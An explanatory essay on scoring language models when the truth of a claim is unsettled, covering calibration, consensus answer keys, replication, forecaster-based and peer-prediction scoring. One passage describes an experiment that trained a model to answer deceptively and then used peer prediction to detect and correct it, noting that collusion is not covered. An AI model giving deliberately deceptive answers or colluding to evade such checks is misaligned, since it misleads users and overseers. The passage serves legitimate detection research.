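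The difference between 0.10 and 0.50 comes mostly from how the researchers scored confidence. The models could say "high", "medium" or "low", which counted as 75%, 50% and 25%. A model that always said "high" would have an error of 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong.

Combining the two groups gives a fairer picture. The paper reports how often each model was right and wrong during the discussions, so one can calculate an overall Brier score. If the models never output "low", one can also estimate how often they output "high".

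| Model | Right | Brier score | Said "high" when right | Said "high" when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.27 | 62% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 0.26 | 72% | 54% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 0.27 | 96% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63% | 0.24 | 91% | 86% |

Stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than three of the four models. Only Claude was noticeably less confident when it was wrong. The other models' stated confidence gave almost no indication of whether they were right. The scores depend partly on counting "high" as 75%, but the last two columns suggest that no other value would have improved them much.

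Reaching agreement didn't solve the problem either. After discussion, GPT-4o and Claude agreed on 365 of their 367 questions. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model acting as judge, nearly always accepted their shared answer and was right 59% of the time. Claude, the better of the two models, was right 65% of the time with its original answers. Discussion had therefore replaced visible disagreement with shared answers that were less reliable than Claude's original ones. GLM and Kimi did somewhat better. After their discussions, the same judge was right 68% of the time, compared with 65% for Kimi's original answers.

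## Claims whose truth is not settled

In some of the medical studies, a panel of specialists decided what counted as the right answer. This does little harm when the panel is right, but on contested claims, expert consensus is often the only standard available for scoring answers.

Suppose the expert consensus is wrong on 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no claims, and a model is right on all 1,000. An evaluator who uses the consensus as the answer key will give the model 95% overall. The model will score 0% on the claims where it disagrees with the experts, because those are the 50 they got wrong. A model that copies the experts will score 100%, although its real accuracy is 95%.

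Any model, good or bad, scores 0% on its disagreement set, because a yes-or-no claim enters that set only if the model's answer differs from the key. The score is therefore the same whether the model or the key is right.

### What agreement alone can prove

Agreement can still show that a model is better than the average expert. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) assume that one expert is at least as likely to be right when another is right. Two experts with accuracy a then agree on at least a² of claims, so a is at most the square root of their rate of agreement. If pairs of experts in a large panel agree on 81% of claims on average, the experts' average accuracy is at most 90%.

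A model's rate of agreement with the panel's majority is a lower limit on its accuracy if, whenever the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. A model that matches the majority on 93% of claims would therefore beat the average expert. Xu and colleagues applied this reasoning to two language tasks, including judging whether a text is positive or negative, and concluded that several models were very probably more accurate than the average human annotator.

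For yes-or-no claims, the assumption about the model means that the model is right more than half the time when the consensus is wrong. That is close to what the evaluator wanted to find out, and the copying model violates it completely. The method also compares the model with individual experts. It can't show that a model is better than the consensus, because the consensus is a single opinion, so there is no disagreement to bring its upper limit below 100%.

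### Later evidence as the answer key

The simplest option is to wait until the claim is settled before scoring it. A correct dissenter will then score well if the claim has a deadline and something other than expert opinion will settle it. But a correct dissenter will score badly if the deadline comes before the evidence does. For example, if a model predicts that a treatment will cause cancer after 20 years and the trial ends after ten, the trial will count against the model.

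Claims can also take longer to settle than a model stays in use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 known outcomes among the 172 questions in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Developers replace their models within months, so a ten-year record would describe a model nobody uses any more.

Replications, which repeat a study with new data, give an answer sooner. SCORE, a programme with 865 researchers, attempted to replicate findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 49% of them replicated. Two groups of human forecasters predicted the results correctly 76% and 78% of the time, while none of three automated systems was consistently effective. Those systems came from a project that began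 in 2019, so their results are weak evidence about current language models. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites work in which the combined forecasts of many language models matched or approached those of human crowds.

A replication can fail even though the effect is real. Suppose replications succeed for 80% of real effects and 5% of effects that aren't real. A model that assigns a 90% probability to an effect being real should assign 72.5% to a successful replication (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05). If the evaluator asks whether the effect is real but scores the answer against the replication, the model gets its best expected score by reporting 72.5% instead of 90%. It is better to ask about the replication directly.

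A model that correctly disputes a claim will score better on average if the proxy is wrong no more often on disputed claims than on others. This condition fails when replications repeat the original study's flaw. Suppose a survey finds that people who drink a certain tea live longer, but only because tea drinkers are richer and richer people live longer. A second survey will find the same thing, and a model that correctly doubted the tea's benefits will lose the point. The choice of proxy matters too. SCORE also checked whether findings held up when researchers repeated the original analysis and when they analyzed the same data in other reasonable ways. These measures were only weakly related to one another and to replication.

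Testing models only on consensus positions that later reversed, such as the view that stress causes most stomach ulcers, selects claims by their outcome, which produces the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose a textbook from 1990 contains 1,000 positions, of which experts have since reversed 40. A model disputes 100 of the 1,000, including 30 of the 40 that were reversed. It would score well on a test made up only of reversals, even though it was right in only 30% of its disputes.

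An evaluator can avoid this by scoring every position in the textbook, but the model would have to be trained only on text from before 1990, because a current model's training data covers the reversals. Even then, the answer key is only a later consensus. If 60 of the positions were wrong, a perfect model would dispute all 60 and get credit for 40. That is much better than 0%, but the model would still be marked down for disputing the 20 that experts haven't yet recognized as mistakes.

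### Scoring against the best forecasters

Another approach replaces the outcome with the opinion of people who have forecast well on other questions. A single outcome is a noisy guide to skill. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who said 6% gets a terrible score even though the forecast was excellent. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), short for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd", instead scores each forecaster by the squared distance between their forecast and a reference forecast. To build the reference for one question, it uses the outcomes of the other questions to find the most accurate competitors, then combines their forecasts. In practice, averaging the forecasts of about the best 5% worked well.

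Srinivasan and colleagues studied the 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions in a 2023 contest. Scores against the reference predicted these people's Brier scores on held-out questions better than their earlier Brier scores did. The study tested only questions with known outcomes. But the reference for a question doesn't depend on that question's own outcome, so an evaluator could in principle use it for a claim that never resolves, provided the same forecasters have a record on claims that do.

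Like the Brier score, this score rewards forecasters for reporting what they expect to be scored against, which here is the reference. A forecaster who thinks the best forecasters will disagree with her on average therefore expects to score better by predicting the reference than by reporting her own probability. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that forecasters have little reason to guess at the reference, since real outcomes determine who enters it. This seems right if the best forecasters make only random errors, which mostly cancel in an average, but it doesn't help with an error they all share.

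Suppose the best forecasters all give a claim a 10% probability, the model gives it 80%, and 80% is correct. If forecasts are scored by squared error against the outcome, where lower is better, the model's expected score is 0.16 and the forecasters' is 0.65. WOMAC instead scores forecasts against the best forecasters' estimate, so the model scores 0.49 and anyone who copies those forecasters scores 0. If the wider crowd says 30% and the best forecasters say 75%, however, the model's 80% scores 0.0025 and the crowd's 30% scores about 0.20. WOMAC can therefore reward a model for disagreeing with ordinary experts, as long as the best experts already disagree with them too.

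Its theory also assumes that all the questions are of the same kind. Where they aren't, the paper suggests learning separate weights for each cluster of similar questions, but a cluster of contested claims has no outcomes from which to learn them. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* describes a variant called proxy scoring, which needs no outcomes. That 2019 paper applies it with a reference made by pushing the average forecast away from 50%. The reference has to be right on average, though, and a correct dissenter risks a bad score exactly when it isn't.

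*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that divides good forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median. In a randomised experiment on questions whose answers later became known, these forecasters were as accurate as people scored on the outcomes, and both were more accurate than people with no incentive for accuracy. The researchers then used the method to rank 13 policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths, although nobody could observe that effect directly.

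Karger and colleagues admit that the method gives a forecaster with private information, such as an article in a language that few people read, a reason to ignore that information. Their remedy is a large team. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for facts that someone might stumble on, but not if all 50 miss the article for the same reason, or if they have read it and wrongly dismissed it.

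### Scores that need no outcome at all

Peer prediction tries to reward honest answers without rewarding mere agreement. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) describe in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a separate model predicts what another respondent will answer, before and after it sees the first respondent's answer. The first respondent earns

$$\ln \Pr(\text{other's answer} \mid \text{own answer}) - \ln \Pr(\text{other's answer})$$

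Someone who understands a tricky problem can often tell where others will go wrong, so an informative answer can help even when it differs from theirs.

Suppose the predictor gives a 95% probability that the other respondent will say yes, and lowers this to 90% when the first respondent says no. The first respondent then loses 0.054 if the other says yes and gains 0.69 if the other also says no. If 10% of others actually say no in such cases, honestly saying no has an expected reward of about 0.02 despite the likely disagreement, while switching to yes has one slightly below zero.

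Saying no stops being rewarded once fewer than about 7% of the other respondents say no. The guarantee assumes that the respondents and the predictor share the same expectations about how answers go together. This assumption fails when a model finds an error nobody else can see, because its dissent does not make dissent by others more likely than the predictor already thought. Qiu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for large and varied groups whose expectations differ, but it assumes that the predictors come from the same population as the respondents. Neither guarantee covers collusion.

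Researchers trained a small Llama model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. It regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the predictor was a much smaller model with 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers worked less well. The answers came from four copies of one model, only one of which was instructed to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can detect a deceptive model among mostly honest peers. It doesn't test the case where a truthful model's peers are honestly mistaken, and models trained on the same text often make the same mistakes.

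Surrogate scoring treats other people's answers as a faulty copy of the truth and corrects for the faults. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) write z for the faulty answer, e₁ for the chance that it says no when the truth is yes, and e₀ for the chance that it says yes when the truth is no. If S is any proper score, the corrected score when z = 1 is

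$$\varphi(p, 1) = \frac{(1-e_0)\,S(p,1) - e_1\,S(p,0)}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

with the roles of 0 and 1 swapped when z = 0. Averaged over the errors in z, this equals the score against the truth.

The opening example shows what the correction achieves and where it goes wrong. Suppose the consensus is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, and three models assign every claim a probability of either 100% or 0%. The table gives their average Brier scores.

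| Model | Against the truth | Against the consensus | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Right on 95%, errors independent of the experts' | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Copies the consensus | 0.05 | 0 | −0.056 |

The surrogate score is correct for the first two models, so the perfect dissenter now gets a perfect score. But the copier scores even better, at −0.056. The correction assumes that the consensus errs independently of the model once the truth is fixed, and a copier makes the same mistakes as the consensus. A language model that learned from the experts' writing probably lies between the second row and the third, so its surrogate score will be too favorable compared with that of a model that reaches its answers independently.

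The evaluator also needs the error rates. Liu and Chen estimate them from how often one, two and three respondents say yes to the same claims, plus one piece of outside information: whether more than half of the claims are true. Without that information, the evaluator couldn't tell whether everyone had swapped yes and no. The estimate assumes that respondents err independently. If all the experts repeat the same 50 mistakes, they always agree, so the estimated error rate is zero and the dissenter again scores 0% on the disagreement set.

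On several sets of human judgments, surrogate scores came close to the scores people would have received against the truth. *Replication Markets* (2020) applied surrogate scoring to scientific claims that nobody had yet tried to replicate, and says that without knowing the truth it can't claim much about whether it found the best experts.

### Testing models against official confidence levels

Climate science has an unusually careful record of what experts think, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many statements in its reports with low, medium, high or very high confidence. *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collected 8,094 of these statements and tested how well three language models could predict the labels of 300. GPT-4 was right for 47% of them when the prompt included four examples and 44% when it didn't, a difference that chance could explain.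 Three people without expertise were right for 36%.

The researchers also numbered the labels from 0 to 3 and measured how much a model's prediction rose when the official label went up by one. A perfect model would score 1, and GPT-4 with examples scored 0.32. All three models overstated the experts' confidence in statements labelled low or medium. This matters to anyone who relies on a chatbot to convey how unsure climate scientists are, although the models tested are now very old.

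*ClimateX* can't show whether the models were overconfident about the climate. The IPCC's labels reflect the evidence and the agreement among scientists, and "medium" doesn't mean that a particular share of such statements will turn out true. If scientists have been too cautious about a statement and a model correctly calls it near-certain, the test counts an error. The prompt also asked for the experts' confidence, so a model should have reported that even when its own estimate differed.

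Some of the models' success may come from memory. The models did better on the report about the physical climate, which came out before GPT-3.5's training data ended, than on the two later reports. Lacombe and colleagues suspect that the models recalled its text, but note that the reports also cover different topics.

A modified version could show whether a model disagrees with the IPCC or has misjudged the consensus. It would ask each model for the IPCC's label and then, separately, for its own probability that the statement is true. A model that gives 95% to a low-confidence statement has misjudged the consensus if it thinks the IPCC labelled the statement "very high", but disagrees with the IPCC if it correctly predicts "low". Only the second kind of answer belongs in a disagreement set, and the evaluator would still need one of the imperfect keys above to score it.

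### From quick claims to slow ones

Most readers will judge an unsettled claim by the model's record on claims that do resolve. Suppose a model has been right in 60% of its disputes with experts about events in the next few months, and it now disputes what they say about the next 50 years. The 60% carries over only if the model is as good relative to the experts on long-term claims as it was on short-term ones, and if the two sides share about as many of their errors. There are reasons to doubt both. Short-term forecasts depend heavily on recent news and on how often similar things have happened, while 50-year forecasts depend more on theory, and neither side gets corrected when its theory is wrong.

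Moderate doubt about whether the model's record carries over can change whom to follow. If the reader thinks there is an even chance that the model will keep winning 60% of disputes, and that otherwise it would win only 35%, its chance of being right is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 35%, or 47.5%.

A short-term record may reveal little about whose long-term forecasts to trust. The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included specialists and superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did about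 equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their short-term record gave no basis for choosing between their long-term forecasts.

Many political disputes are partly about values. "The minimum wage should rise" depends on how many jobs would disappear and how much pay would go up, but also on how much a lost job matters compared with someone else's raise. A model's record can be relevant to the first two questions but not to the third. Other disputes are about what a policy would cause, and we can observe what happens with the policy or without it, but never both. Asking for one forecast with the policy and another without it doesn't solve this. Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain that governments are more likely to require masks when deaths are high, so a forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still predict more deaths if there is a mandate.

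The errors may also lean one way. If most experts in a field share a political outlook, their mistakes on charged topics may favour it, and a model trained on their writing may pick up the same bias. Training a model to be neutral could also distort its probabilities by pulling them towards 50% on political claims only. A record of forecasts about sports results and interest rates wouldn't reveal either problem.

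Some political claims do resolve, though, and an evaluator can sort these in advance by which side would welcome the result, then check calibration separately for each side. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to each of 200 claims about budgets, crime and employment, half of them welcome to the left and half to the right. If 80 of the claims welcome to the left come true and 60 of those welcome to the right, the model is perfectly calibrated overall but underrates the first group and overrates the second. With 100 independent claims on each side, a gap of 20 percentage points is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Finding no gap would be some evidence that the model's record carries over to similar disputes that haven't resolved.

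When a claim will take years to settle, an evaluator can check whether the model's advantage over experts shrinks as the forecasting period gets longer. If the advantage is the same at one month, one year and three years, a reader has some reason to expect it at five years, but much less reason to expect it at 50.

The slow claim may also produce early evidence. Before any comes in, the evaluator can ask what each side expects to see within two years if it is right. Suppose some early sign has a 60% chance of appearing if the model's view is correct and a 20% chance if the experts' view is. If the sign appears, the odds that the model's view is correct should triple, so a reader who began at 40% should move to 67%. Both sides have to commit to their numbers in advance, because otherwise either could claim afterwards to have expected the sign.
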